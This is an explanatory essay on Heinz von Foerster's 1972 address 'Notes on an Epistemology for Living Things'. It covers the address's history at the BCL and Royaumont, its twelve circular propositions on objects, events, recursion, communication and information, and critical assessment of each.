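# Heinz von Foerster's "Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things" (1972)

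## The 1972 address and the problem it sets

"Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things" is a short paper on how living beings come to know anything. Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002), an Austrian-American physicist who founded the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois, gave it as an address in France on 7 September 1972. Much of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, is about what separates knowledge from opinion. Von Foerster asked what an organism must do to have a world of objects and events at all, and he looked for an answer that would also apply to the person giving it.

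### Von Foerster and cybernetics

Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, which studies systems whose effects act back on their causes. In the standard example, a thermostat switches a heater on and off according to the room's temperature, and the heater changes that temperature. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, its founders met regularly in New York at Josiah Macy Foundation conferences on "circular causal and feedback mechanisms". The conferences brought together engineers, mathematicians, psychiatrists and anthropologists.

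Von Foerster joined them more or less by accident. In *A Brief History of the BCL*, Müller (2000) describes him on his arrival in the United States in 1949 as a technician and inventor, not yet a scientist by European or American standards. He had studied technical physics in Vienna and, during the war, did basic research that the Nazi regime directed towards weapons. In 1944 he submitted a dissertation at Breslau and took the examinations, but he never received the doctorate that some reference works credit him with, because he could not produce the required "proof of Aryan descent". After the war he worked as a technician and radio journalist, and on the side he wrote a small book on memory. The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch came across it and, as von Foerster recalls in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), found no other work on memory whose predictions matched the experimental results.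 McCulloch invited him to the 1949 Macy conference, and the group promptly made him the editor of its proceedings.

The BCL opened on 1 January 1958, funded mainly by the US Air Force and Navy, which then paid for a great deal of research without military purpose. Its staff and guests worked on self-organising systems, networks of artificial neurons and machines that perceive. By 1972 the BCL was in trouble because the Mansfield Amendment had restricted military funding to projects with direct military applications, and Müller notes that the laboratory had none. It closed after von Foerster retired in the mid-1970s. He gave the address in the laboratory's last years, when epistemology was becoming central to his work, partly through his exchanges with the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, whose biology of cognition the paper uses.

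### The colloquium at Royaumont

Von Foerster gave the address at a colloquium on "the unity of man" at the abbey of Royaumont, north of Paris. The sociologist Edgar Morin and the molecular biologist Jacques Monod, who wrote *Chance and Necessity*, initiated the colloquium, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. In an interview, *Edgar avait raison* (Piattelli-Palmarini and Fischler), one of the organisers recalled that the human sciences of the time treated cultures, beliefs and behaviour as endlessly variable, and that the colloquium was meant to look for what all humans share. Examples included the smile and the "eyebrow flash", a quick raising of the brows by which people everywhere show recognition.

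The colloquium's subtitle referred to biological invariants and cultural universals. Von Foerster holds that terms such as "biological invariants" make sense only once someone has established the logical properties of invariance and change. An ethologist who reports the same smile in two populations, for example, has already applied some standard of sameness. Von Foerster also had an empirical reason to examine invariance first. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and others had found that young children acquire "object constancy", the ability to take a thing as the same thing over time. Von Foerster infers that language and culture can bias this ability. If so, the search for universals rests on a skill that may itself vary. The studies he cites show that children acquire the skill, but the paper offers no evidence on whether it differs between cultures.

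The address exists in several printed versions. The laboratory issued it in 1972 as the 24-page BCL Report No. 9.3. A French version followed in 1974, in the proceedings that Morin and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini edited for Éditions du Seuil (pages 401–417). Seuil also published the papers and debates in paperback parts, including a volume on the human brain, *L'unité de l'homme. 2, Le cerveau humain*, presented and annotated by Béjin (1974). The French title uses *objets vivants*, "living objects", although the paper denies objects any primary status. Most readers now use the English text in *Understanding Understanding* (2003, pages 247–259), which describes it as an adaptation of the address. It differs from the text labelled as the BCL report, so anyone quoting the paper needs to specify the version. The 2003 text also gives the propositions twice, first in a prose preview and then, slightly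 reworded, in the formal notes.

### Why biology should supply a theory of the observer

Von Foerster opens by noting that physicists had to revise the basic notions of natural science early in the twentieth century, and he predicts that biologists will have to revise the basic notions of science itself before the century ends.

Classical scientists sought an objective description of a world without subjects. Physicists found contradictions in that ideal and had to admit at least one subject, an observer, to remove them. Einstein showed that observations are relative to the observer's coordinate system, and Heisenberg showed that observing affects the thing observed, so the observer can no longer hope to make predictions. It is now a truism that a description of the universe implies someone who describes it, but science still lacks a theory of this observer. Only living organisms qualify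 as observers, so the task falls to biologists. Because biologists are also alive, the theory must account for them and for their writing of it.

The appeal to physics is the weakest part of this, because "observer" means a frame of reference or a measuring device in the premises about physics and a living subject in the conclusion. In special relativity, the length of a rod does depend on the coordinate system in which it is measured. But a coordinate system doesn't need a person in it, and the theory has exact rules for converting values between systems, as well as quantities that are the same in all of them. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2, no quantum state can have both a sharply defined position and a sharply defined momentum. This follows from the mathematics of the theory, which doesn't mention a person looking. Heisenberg's early illustration did involve an act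 of observation, in which light fine enough to locate an electron also knocks it off course, but a photographic plate in an empty room would register the light equally well. The relation doesn't end prediction either, since quantum mechanics predicts the statistics of such measurements very accurately. Some physicists, including Eugene Wigner, have given consciousness a role in measurement, but that interpretation is disputed and von Foerster does not argue for it.

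In "Disorder/Order: Discovery or Invention?", a lecture he published in 1984, von Foerster instead dates the observer's first entry into science to the 1870s, when James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann explained the laws of heat by the motion of molecules. They could reduce pressure and temperature to molecular properties, but for entropy, he says, they had to consider whether someone can still tell two states apart. This example suits him better, because observers make distinctions and the 1972 paper emphasizes this. Still, an instrument can also register a difference or fail to.

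The argument does not depend on physics, since a description implies a describer whatever Heisenberg found. But this alone does not require the describer to appear in the description, just as a good map need not show its mapmaker. A description of the universe must include the describer only if it is meant to be complete, because the describer is part of the universe. On this reading, the subjectless universe of classical science is incomplete. That is a weaker charge than the contradiction von Foerster alleges, but it is enough to justify asking for a theory of the observer.

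Whether the theory belongs to biology depends on the premise that only living things observe, but the opening gives no reason for this premise. The paper later defines a "description" as the outward result of a computation, and one of its examples is the 12 that a mechanical desk calculator shows after someone enters 5 and 7. If the calculator makes descriptions, then making descriptions cannot distinguish living things from other things. "Observer" in the paper must therefore mean a living being that makes descriptions. This meaning depends on the word "living", which the paper does not define until its seventh proposition.

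The last step, the inclusion of the theorist, can be weak or strong. A theory of digestion applies to the physiologist who wrote it, but a theory of describing applies to its author more closely, because writing the theory is itself an act of describing. Von Foerster wanted more. In "Cybernetics of Epistemology", a lecture printed in German in 1974, he requires that one be able to deduce the writing of the laws of biology from those laws: "they have to write themselves." Deriving the general capacity to write theories is an intelligible goal, but deriving the writing of one particular theory would also require its author's history, which no general law contains. The 1972 requirement that the biologist account for "his writing this theory" could mean either.

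Von Foerster grants that science had respectable grounds for excluding the observer, since statements that include their own speaker can produce paradoxes, such as the liar paradox. But he thinks the exclusion does too much harm. He says, without giving examples, that it creates the ethical problems of scientific activity and cripples the study of life, from molecules to societies.

### "How do we know?"

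Von Foerster then states the problem explicitly. Classical inquiry first postulates an objective world that is "description-invariant", meaning that it stays the same no matter who describes it or how, and then tries to describe it. The new task is to develop a description-invariant "subjective world", one that includes the observer.

The phrase seems to describe an impossible world, one that belongs to a subject and yet does not vary with the description. Von Foerster does not define it or use it again in the notes, but his next sentence suggests a way to read it. Science, he says, perpetually asks "How?" and not "What?", so the task calls for an epistemology of "How do we know?" and not of "What do we know?". Observers may know different things, but the operations by which they come to know them could be common to all observers. An account of those operations would then hold for any observer,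 including its author. In preferring "how", von Foerster follows the classical tradition.

A philosopher who asks how we know that the earth is round usually wants the grounds that justify the belief. Von Foerster is asking about the mechanism by which we acquire knowledge. In the 1974 lecture he calls epistemology a theory of "knowledge acquisition", as opposed to a theory of knowledge. Even a fully correct account of that mechanism could leave open which of an organism's results are true, because organisms presumably reach their errors by much the same operations.

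### Twelve propositions in a circle

Eighty numbered notes follow the statement of the problem and the prose preview. The twelve with whole numbers are the propositions. The others are comments, and their decimals show what they comment on, so 5.31 comments on 5.3, and 5.3 on 5. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which the paper quotes, uses the same kind of numbering. Proposition 6 has thirteen comments, while Proposition 11, that the environment contains no information, has none.

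A representation, in the list below, is what an organism has of some entity at some instant. A relator is a physical mechanism that computes a relation, and its order is the number of levels of computation it works on. In paraphrase the propositions are:

1. We experience the environment as the place where objects reside, at rest, in motion or changing.
2. Invariance and change are logical properties of representations, and whoever ignores this runs into paradoxes.
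3. Write representations formally, as R and S, over two sets of variables with the provisional names "entities" and "instants".
4. Consider the relations between R and S.
5. Objects and events are not primitive experiences; they are representations of relations.
6. In operational terms, computing a relation is a way of representing it.
7. A living organism is a third-order relator that computes the relations maintaining its own integrity.
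8. A theory of communication must not include symbols, words or messages among its primary terms.
9. An organism's descriptions take the form of movements, so the logic of descriptions arises from the logic of movements.
10. The information in a description depends on what an observer is able to infer from it.
11. The environment contains no information; it is as it is.
12. The same as Proposition 1.

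The last proposition returns to the first, so a reader can start anywhere. Von Foerster says that he cut the circle before Proposition 1 only for convenience. He offers the propositions as a minimal framework within which his concepts are to acquire their meaning. Concepts can legitimately be defined in terms of one another, but such definitions cannot show that the concepts apply to anything. The circle would be worthless as a proof, because the conclusion would be among the premises. Some propositions, such as the third and fourth, are instructions to the reader, so they cannot be true or false.

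Nearly all of them depend on the word "computation", which von Foerster uses for any operation, numerical or not, that transforms, modifies, rearranges or orders symbols or the physical things that embody them. He says he wants readers to feel that such operations are realizable, in "grown nervous tissue" or in "constructed machines". His laboratory had built such machines. The best known, the Numarete, counted the objects placed in front of it. According to Müller, it used photocells and two-state electronic switches, all working in parallel, to simulate a network of idealised nerve cells. The arrangement of its parts let it find the number without going through the objects one by one.

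This definition of computing is wide enough to include a river that sorts gravel by size, because the river also orders physical things. We therefore learn little from the claim that an organism computes its objects until we know which operations it carries out, on what, and in what sequence. The 1972 paper specifies these operations through the formalism that begins with Proposition 3. It contains no circuit or model of nervous tissue that would identify them.

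## How objects and events are computed

Proposition 1 includes objects that change, and von Foerster asks what a "changing object" could be. When someone rotates a cube, we see a new shape but take it to be the same cube. The series continues with a tree that grows, an old schoolmate who turns up after twenty years, a friend who suffers a severe stroke, and the men Circe turns into beasts. Most people become unsure at some point in this series whether the person or object is still the same, and von Foerster asks who says that it is. We can say that the tree has changed only if we already take it to be one tree, and that it has stayed the same only if we have in mind some way it could have differed. He concludes that change presupposes invariance and invariance presupposes change.

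In Proposition 2, von Foerster assigns invariance and change to representations, and he supports this with two paradoxes. The first is "the distinct being the same". If we write this as x₁ = x₂, we use two indices for one thing. If we write x = x, we learn something about the equals sign but nothing about x. The second paradox is "the same being distinct", which we would have to write as x ≠ x, and that makes no sense.

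The first formula, x₁ = x₂, makes more sense than von Foerster allows. The equation x² − 2x + 1 = 0 has a double root, and a student who writes x₁ = x₂ = 1 tells us that the two roots are equal. "The morning star is the evening star" was informative for a similar reason, because astronomers had found that two appearances belonged to one planet. These cases support von Foerster, since the difference lies in how we come by the thing and not in the thing itself. The paradox of change supports him less. An apple that is whole at noon and peeled at five past is no more contradictory than a road that is wide in one town and narrow in the next. Adding the time removes the contradiction, but we can attach the time to the apple's own properties as easily as to someone's representations of the apple. The paradox therefore shows only that describing change requires a second variable. Von Foerster's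 stronger claim, that objects "owe their existence" to the properties of representations, needs a further argument.

### An apple, a knife and two instants

In Proposition 3, which introduces the second variable, x stands for entities and t for instants. Rᵢⱼ is the representation of entity i at instant j, and Sₖₗ is the representation of instant k regarding entity l. Representations with different indices are distinct, but von Foerster adds that no one can judge them distinct without a mechanism that computes the distinction.

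Von Foerster compares representations because nobody can hold a peeled apple next to the same apple unpeeled. We can, however, compare the peeled apple we see now with the unpeeled apple we remember, because we have the perception and the memory at the same moment.

Suppose the apple is entity 1 and the knife is entity 2, with instant 1 before the peeling and instant 2 after it.

| | Before peeling | After peeling |
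|---|---|---|
| Apple | whole: R₁₁, S₁₁ | peeled: R₁₂, S₂₁ |
| Knife | clean: R₂₁, S₁₂ | wet: R₂₂, S₂₂ |

The two symbols in each cell concern the same entity at the same instant, with the indices in opposite order. In Proposition 4, von Foerster considers relations between R and S in general, then singles out the "Equivalence Relation" Equ(Rᵢⱼ, Sⱼᵢ), which holds inside each cell. He illustrates it with grammar, where "The horse gallops" corresponds to "The gallop horses". He attributes the second pattern to "some African languages" without naming any.

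Objects and events appear when the mechanism matches only one of the two variables. To get an object, it matches the entity and ignores the instant:

Equ(Rᵢⱼ, Sₖᵢ) = Obj(xᵢ)

In the example, R₁₁ is the apple at the first instant and S₂₁ is the second instant regarding the apple. They share the apple and differ in the instant, so the result is the apple as an object. Von Foerster calls this branch of the computation "abstraction". The object receives a "name", a label that stays fixed while the instants vary. To get an event, the mechanism matches the instant and ignores the entity:

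Equ(Rᵢⱼ, Sⱼₗ) = Eve(tⱼ)

Here R₁₁ is combined with S₁₂, which concerns the knife at the first instant. The result is an event, the moment when the apple was whole and the knife clean. Von Foerster calls this branch "memory" and the event's label "time". In the table, objects are rows and events are columns, and he draws the two as a grid whose lines support each other. His names for the branches can mislead, because we need memory in the ordinary sense to recognise the peeled apple as the one that was whole a minute ago, and he calls that branch "abstraction".

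Proposition 5 follows directly, because each of these results represents a relation.

### What the indices already contain

To compute the apple, a mechanism has to pair R₁₁ with S₂₁ and not with S₂₂, because R₁₁ and S₂₁ both carry a 1 for the apple. But giving them the same index presupposes that they refer to the same apple, which is what the mechanism was supposed to compute. If someone swaps the peeled apple for another peeled apple while the observer looks away, the observer has to work out whether the new representation belongs to entity 1 or to some entity 3 before von Foerster's formula can be applied.

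He saw that he was talking about things he had not yet defined, and he gives two replies. One is that the names "entities" and "instants" for the variables are tentative, a concession to clarity, and that removing them does not change the argument. Even if that is so, the circularity remains, because it is in the numbers. Removing the names also creates a problem that he does not mention. The two formulas are symmetric, so exchanging R with S and x with t turns one into the other, and without the names nothing marks the rows as objects and the columns as events.

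His other reply, in note 4.3, is that the concepts "objects", "event", "name", "time", "abstraction", "memory", "invariance" and "change" generate each other. Such mutual dependence can be harmless. For example, the equations x + y = 12 and x − y = 2 determine x and y only when taken together. In developmental psychology, similarly, Ernst von Glasersfeld points out in *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self* that Piaget thought children build the concepts of object, space, causality and time in a single construction, rather than starting with the concept of an object and adding the others later.

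The two equations have a solution, however, because they contain data. Without their indices, the four representations in the table can be arranged as two things at two instants in six ways, since there are three ways to pair them into things and, for each of these, two ways to pair them into instants. In one of the six, a whole apple turns into a wet knife while a clean knife turns into a peeled apple. The concepts generate each other equally well in all six. To choose among them, an organism needs a further criterion, such as resemblance, smooth movement from place to place, or what happens when it reaches out and grasps the thing. Bertrand Russell, who in 1914 tried to construct things out of their appearances, required the series of appearances to obey the laws of physics. Von Foerster gives no criterion. His formulas specify what an object is once someone has sorted the representations,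 but not how to sort them.

### Many realities, or none outside

Von Foerster would probably have welcomed the six arrangements. In note 5.3 he says that the computation of equivalence is not unique, so objects and events are not unique either. He takes this to explain how there can be an arbitrary number of internally consistent taxonomies, determined by language, and of internally consistent realities, determined by culture. The arithmetic supports him, since ten items can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. But internal consistency is a weak test. The arrangement in which an apple turns into a knife is also consistent, yet an animal that acted on it would go hungry. Von Foerster offers no data on how many of the possible arrangements an organism could live by, which is an empirical question.

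Von Foerster defines the environment as a representation of relations between objects and events, Env(Obj, Eve). In his prose preview, he calls it "a purely personal affair" that anatomical or cultural factors constrain. But a culture consists largely of other people, so if it constrains what someone computes, the result is not purely personal.

In the same passage he writes that the postulate of an external, objective reality "disappears" and gives way to a reality determined by internal computations. The only work he cites there is *A Separate Reality* (1971) by Carlos Castaneda, who presented his books as a record of his apprenticeship to Don Juan, a Yaqui shaman in Mexico. In 1976 the psychologist Richard de Mille published an exposé. Truzzi (1977) reviewed it and found it convincing because de Mille had shown that Castaneda's timetables contradict each other and had compared his descriptions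 with known studies of Yaqui culture. Brown (2026), in *The sham shaman*, reviews a new biography according to which Don Juan never existed and Castaneda never made the trips to the desert. Castaneda took Don Juan's outlook largely from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied how people construct and maintain their social order, and also borrowed from Wittgenstein and German phenomenology.

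Von Foerster could not have known de Mille's findings in 1972, and no step in his formalism depends on Castaneda. But Castaneda's book was the closest thing in the paper to a field report of a culturally determined reality. Because Castaneda assembled it from Western theories about how people construct their world, it is not independent evidence for those theories. The 2003 edition keeps the citation without comment.

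Note 5.4 is worded more carefully than the preview. Von Foerster writes there that an external environment "is not a necessary prerequisite" for computing a reality, because the computation works on primitive experiences. This is true of his formulas, which contain no variable for an outside world, but it does not follow that there is no such world. In the lecture he printed in 1974, he describes a similar step, which is a decision about vocabulary. Once he has redefined cognition as the computing of descriptions, he says, "the reality" has disappeared, "as now there is no more talk about reality".

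"Prerequisite" can also mean a condition without which the computing could not take place. Von Foerster had earlier insisted that an environment is necessary in this sense. In his 1960 paper "On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environments", he called it a *conditio sine qua non*, because a self-organising system depends on energy and order from outside. A nervous system that computes a reality also needs energy. By his earlier account, then, an organism must live in an outside world to compute a reality, even though it can do the computing without assuming that such a world exists.

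Others close to his views took the weaker reading. In a 2003 essay, quoted in Syscoi's *objects tokens for eigen behaviors* (2021), the mathematician Louis Kauffman discusses von Foerster's later account of objects and adds that it is "not to deny an underlying reality" from which objects come. Von Glasersfeld, in *Distinguishing the Observer*, grants that the old sceptical arguments are enough, without biology, to refute the belief that we can know a world in itself. He thinks we still need a new explanation of how our knowledge relates to the "medium" we live in. The primitive experiences of note 5.4 need such an explanation, because von Foerster does not say where they come from.

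### Computing on computations

Up to this point the mechanism takes in representations and computes relations between them. In Proposition 6 von Foerster adds that the computation of a relation is itself a representation of that relation, R = Cmp(Rel). The output can then serve as the input of a further computation. The apple, as the result of comparing two representations, is a second-order representation:

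R⁽²⁾ = Cmp(Rel(Rᵢⱼ, Sₖₗ))

Someone who judges that the apple is to the left of the knife relates two such results, making a third-order judgement. Von Foerster calls this recursion, which he defines as substituting a function for its own argument. For example, doubling 3 gives 6, doubling that result gives 12, and doubling again gives 24. The machines that carry out such computations also have orders. A machine that accepts programs for writing programs is a second-order relator, and von Foerster treats a living organism as a third-order one.

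Why should a computation count as a representation? Von Foerster answers with metaphors, the first of them an infinite product that the English mathematician John Wallis found in the seventeenth century:

2 × 2/1 × 2/3 × 4/3 × 4/5 × 6/5 × 6/7 × …

The running results are 2, 4, 2.67, 3.56, 2.84, 3.41, 2.93 and so on. They alternate below and above π (3.14159…) and approach it slowly. After two hundred fractions, the product is still only 3.134. Von Foerster says that since this procedure defines π and π is a number, we may take the number as a representation of the procedure. But the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … also leads to π, so no one can tell from the number which procedure produced it. This one-way relation is weaker than the "equivalence" of computation and representation that he wants to illustrate.

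The desk calculator that turns 5 and 7 into 12 fits the proposition better, because its arrangement of wheels and pegs represents the relation of addition. A machine built differently might show the same sum as 2² × 3. Von Foerster uses the two machines to support his claim that objects and events are not unique. But 12 and 2² × 3 are the same number, and anyone who can multiply can convert one into the other. If the realities of two cultures differed only in this way, each could be translated into the other. For his stronger claim, he would need an example such as an apple before and after peeling, which one machine computes as one object and the other as two.

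It is also unclear which relation the wheels represent. If someone adds 1 to 99,999,999 on a calculator with eight digit wheels, it shows a row of zeros. Its mechanism fits "addition that starts again at a hundred million" better than it fits addition. We call it an adding machine because we know what we want from it, so even here an observer has to decide what the computation represents.

Von Foerster's last example is the brain. His nervous tissue computes the utterance "These are my grandmother's spectacles", but the tissue resembles neither his grandmother nor her spectacles. He says it contains no "trace" of either, just as the calculator's wheels and pegs contain no traces of 12. He is surely right about resemblance. In the preface to *Understanding Understanding* he makes the same point with a meal: if someone asks what he ate on the plane, he says "scrambled eggs" and does not produce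 scrambled eggs. But he goes too far in denying any trace, because the calculator is a poor model of learning. It adds 5 and 7 equally well whether or not it has done so before. A person can recognise the spectacles only after having met them or heard about them, and this must have left some lasting difference in the nervous tissue. That difference is a trace in the plain sense of an effect that remains, even if it doesn't look like spectacles.

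### The liar sentence

Von Foerster admits that recursive expressions seem to invite "all kinds of logical mischief". He numbers the orders of representation so that nobody confuses a representation with a representation of that representation. If we apply this rule to sentences, a sentence can only be about the truth of sentences of a lower order. "This sentence is false" breaks the rule because it is about its own truth, so the paradox cannot arise.

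The text labelled as the BCL report contains a passage, absent from the 2003 book, in which von Foerster claims that the liar sentence settles on "true". This is wrong, because such a sentence is false if and only if it is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains. If x is its truth value, we need x = not-x, and neither true nor false satisfies that. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the equation becomes x = 1 − x, whose only solution is ½.

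Going through the steps one at a time does not help. Suppose the sentence is not true. Then things are as it describes them, so it is true. But then things are not as it describes them, so it is not true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) explains that in this theory, which logicians developed to model such reasoning, the value flips at every step. We could get "true" every time by starting from "true" and looking only at every second step, but we could get "false" every time by starting from "false". "This sentence is true" keeps whatever value we give it, but since we can consistently call it either true or false, it gives no reason to prefer "true".

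Von Foerster later published a sentence with the same problem. In his 1976 paper on objects, he says that no number word correctly completes "This sentence is composed of … letters". If we write "thirty-nine", the sentence has 41 letters, and if we correct it to "forty-one", it has 39.

The biologist Francisco Varela, who worked with Maturana, proposed another solution in a paper submitted in 1975. He had shown that a two-valued calculus becomes inconsistent when it admits expressions that refer to themselves, so he added a third value, which he called autonomous. An equation like x = not-x can then have a solution, but the solution is still not "true". The third value also leaves some versions of the liar paradox unresolved. A sentence that is true if and only if it is *not true* causes the same difficulty, because "not true" covers both false sentences and those with the third value.

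A recursion can end in one value, several or none. So anyone who defines a thing recursively, as von Foerster later does with the living organism, still has to show that something satisfies the definition.

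## The organism, communication and information

In Proposition 7, von Foerster applies recursion to the living organism, which he writes Ω. An organism is a third-order relator that computes the relations maintaining its own integrity, and he condenses this into one expression:

Ω{Equ[R(Ω(Obj)), S(Eve(Ω))]}

He does not explain how to read it. If the symbols keep their earlier meanings, we can work from the inside outwards:

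| Part | Reading |
|---|---|
| Ω(Obj) | what the organism does with an object |
| R(Ω(Obj)) | its representation of doing so |
| Eve(Ω) | an event that concerns the organism |
| S(Eve(Ω)) | its representation of that event |
| Equ[…, …] | the match between the two representations |
| Ω{…} | the organism computing this match |

When a cat pats a ball, for example, it represents what it does with the ball and what happens to the cat itself, such as the resistance against its paw. If it matches the two, it can tell a ball it has pushed from one that rolls by itself. Ω occurs three times in the expression because the cat acts on the ball, undergoes the event and computes the match. Von Foerster calls the expression recursive in Ω, and the organism "its own ultimate object".

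The expression has no equals sign, so it sets no condition that a candidate could fail to satisfy. We could turn it into a test by defining an organism as whatever computes this match about itself, but a robot vacuum cleaner that compares its wheel commands with its bumper signals would pass. Computing the match also does not keep anything alive, since someone can work out exactly how dehydrated she is and still die of thirst. Drinking and digesting would count as computing under von Foerster's wide definition, but the expression contains only a comparison of representations.

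He also does not derive the number three. We can reconstruct it from note 6.21, where he counts a first-order representation as a relation of order zero. An object relates such representations, so it has order one. What the organism does with the object has order two, and the match with an event has order three. But this count ignores the order of the Ω inside the brackets. If an organism of order n computes something that already contains an organism of order n, its own order must be at least n + 1, which is impossible for any finite n.

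Spreading the recursion over time would help. A calculator can use its last result as its next input and remain the same machine, and an organism could likewise compute on what it computed a moment ago. The order of its results would then keep rising from three.

Note 7.2 adds that an organism is self-conscious if it can compute a representation of this relation. But according to Proposition 6, to compute a relation is already to represent it, so every organism that fits Proposition 7, including bacteria, would be self-conscious. To avoid this, von Foerster would need a further level at which the organism represents its own computing.

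### Autopoiesis

Von Foerster credits the recursive definition to Maturana, who developed it with Varela into the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. The 1972 paper comes from the period of closest exchange between Maturana and the BCL, which was between 1968 and 1973, according to the history *Cybernetics in Chile*.

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, describe an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces its own components. A living cell produces its own boundary, since its metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane that holds the metabolism together. A car factory is not autopoietic because it makes cars rather than car factories, and an observer has to decide where it begins and ends.

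Von Foerster's expression contains no components, no production and no boundary. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, argue that these are essential, because a living system consists of unstable parts and has to keep making new ones. They contrast autopoiesis with the cybernetics of W. Ross Ashby, who worked at the BCL and described systems by the changing states of fixed components. In the biological models that Bich and Arnellos prefer, functions operate on other functions. Von Foerster's expression shares this feature, since Ω operates on something that contains Ω, but nothing in the expression wears out. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, simulated a minimal autopoietic system on a computer. Nobody could program such a system from von Foerster's expression alone, because it does not specify the parts or how they make each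 other.

The two accounts also differ on what the organism does. Maturana and Varela hold that an autopoietic system has no inputs or outputs. Outside events disturb it and it compensates, but any correlation between the disturbances and the compensations belongs to an observer's description. Von Foerster has the organism itself compute such a relation, because his account requires that it be able to become an observer. The paper does not use the word "closure", which he later applied to such circular organisation.

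### Communication without messages

An object that an organism computes may be another organism, Ω*, which may in turn compute the first. Suppose Anna and Ben meet in a narrow corridor. Anna steps left because she expects Ben to step right, and she expects this because she thinks he expects her to step left. Von Foerster writes such nested representations as a series that alternates between the two organisms and calls it "the nucleus of a theory of communication". The series can become cyclic when one level repeats another an even number of levels below it. The number is even because every second level belongs to the same organism.

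Von Foerster proposes what he calls a "teleological" theory, meaning one that explains by goals. Each organism has the goal of keeping its representation of the other stable while the other acts on it. Maturana and Varela, by contrast, regard purposes as something an observer reads into a living system. In von Foerster's theory, it no longer matters whether you see the colour of an object as I see it. That is plausible if the difference could never show in anyone's behaviour. But if Ben is colour-blind and keeps picking unripe tomatoes, Anna cannot keep a stable representation of him until she has asked whether he sees colours as she does.

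Proposition 8 rules out symbols, words and messages as primary terms of the theory, because von Foerster thinks a theory that starts from messages takes communication for granted. He calls such a theory a "technology". This is a fair demand on explanations, but it is not an objection to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Shannon started from a set of possible messages because he wanted to know how much a channel can carry, not how something becomes a message.

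Von Foerster's demand that a theory of communication not presuppose symbols or messages can be met. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described games in which signals start without any meaning. One player sees whether it is raining and raises a red or a blue flag. The other sees only the flag and decides whether to take an umbrella. Once they settle on a pattern that works for both, the red flag means rain, although the theory did not assume this meaning. Lewis worked out how the players' expectations support each other, whereas von Foerster gives only the form in which such expectations are nested.

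In note 8.2, von Foerster writes that one organism cannot share another's nervous activity, and he takes this to suggest that nothing can be "communicated". This follows only if communicating means transferring nervous activity. If Anna tells Ben that the train leaves at six and he is on the platform at six, she has communicated something to him without transferring her nervous activity. Two notes later, von Foerster defines communication as an observer's interpretation of an interaction between two organisms, either of which may be the observer. This definition allows for such cases.

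If the organism puts itself in the place of the partner, the result is the word "I", which von Foerster paraphrases as "the observed relation between myself and observing myself". Because the phrase contains "myself", we can substitute the whole phrase for that word, and so on without end. Each substitution raises the order by one, which is why he calls "I" a relator of infinite order. A finite brain could not hold infinitely many separate levels, but it could follow a finite rule that has no stopping point. He does not show that the process settles on anything. Speakers also don't need this recursion to use the pronoun, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The recursion is more plausible as a sketch of self-consciousness than as an account of the word "I".

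### Approach, withdrawal and "not"

Organisms make their descriptions by moving, and in Proposition 9 von Foerster looks for the origin of logic in movement. A substance may attract an organism at a weak concentration and repel it at a strong one. He calls approach and withdrawal the precursors of "yes" and "no", and derives two laws of logic from them. The law of excluded contradiction rules out "x and not-x", and the law of excluded middle guarantees "x or not-x".

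The law of contradiction fits approach and withdrawal, since an animal cannot move towards a thing and away from it at once. The law of excluded middle does not, because the animal can also stay where it is, and von Foerster's diagram of movement against concentration includes this case. We could restore the law by letting "no" mean "not approaching", which covers both staying and leaving. But then "no" no longer means withdrawal, and we have used "not" to define "no".

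Von Foerster supports the biological origin of negation with a passage from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* that says nothing in reality corresponds to the sign for "not". The passage is 4.0621, as the Wittgenstein Project's text confirms, but von Foerster cites it as 6.0621, a number that does not exist in the book. Wittgenstein argues that two negations cancel. If "not" named a thing, "it is not the case that the cat is not on the mat" would mention that thing twice, but the sentence means only "the cat is on the mat".

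Von Foerster infers in note 9.21 that negation must arise within the organism. But a sign that names nothing in the world need not name something in the organism. "Not" may just be a rule for using sentences, which speakers share and which a simple electronic switch can also follow. Wittgenstein wrote that psychology is no closer to philosophy than any other natural science. Von Foerster's quotation from him stops just before the sentence in which he adds that the same reality corresponds to a proposition and its negation; the cat's location determines which of the two is true.

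Von Foerster bases his account of truth and falsehood on the conditioned reflex, quoting the philosopher Susanne Langer, who saw in it the birthplace of error and so of truth. A dog that has learned to expect meat after a bell salivates when it hears the bell. If no meat comes, the dog has made a mistake. He concludes that truth values depend on behaviour. They do, but they also depend on whether the meat comes, since the dog salivates in either case.

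### Measuring information

The definition of information begins with an observer, Ω, who watches another organism make a description. The observer has an internal representation of this description and another of the environment. The information gained is the set of relations between these two that the observer can compute. If there are m such relations, the amount of information in bits is

H = log₂ m

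Suppose a dog barks, and a neighbour can relate the bark to eight equally likely occurrences in the street. Then H = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With only two she gets 1 bit. If the relations are not equally likely, von Foerster weights each by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For four relations with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. Someone who knows nothing about dogs may get a different figure from the same bark, so information is relative to an observer.

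Shannon's formula measures the uncertainty that a message can remove, but von Foerster applies it to what the observer can compute from the description. A neighbour who knows that this dog barks only at the postman can compute just one relation, so she gets log₂ 1 = 0 bits, although she has learned exactly what is going on. The formula also wouldn't work if m counted the conclusions that someone can draw, though a radiologist would then get more from an X-ray than a layman does. The radiologist may hold eight conclusions at once, whereas the probabilities in the formula must add up to one, which requires mutually exclusive alternatives.

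In Proposition 10, von Foerster states this dependence on the observer in terms of inferences rather than numbers, and derives "necessity" and "chance" from it. Necessity arises because we can make infallible deductions, and chance because we cannot make infallible inductions. He concludes that both belong to our attempts to describe the world and not to the world itself.

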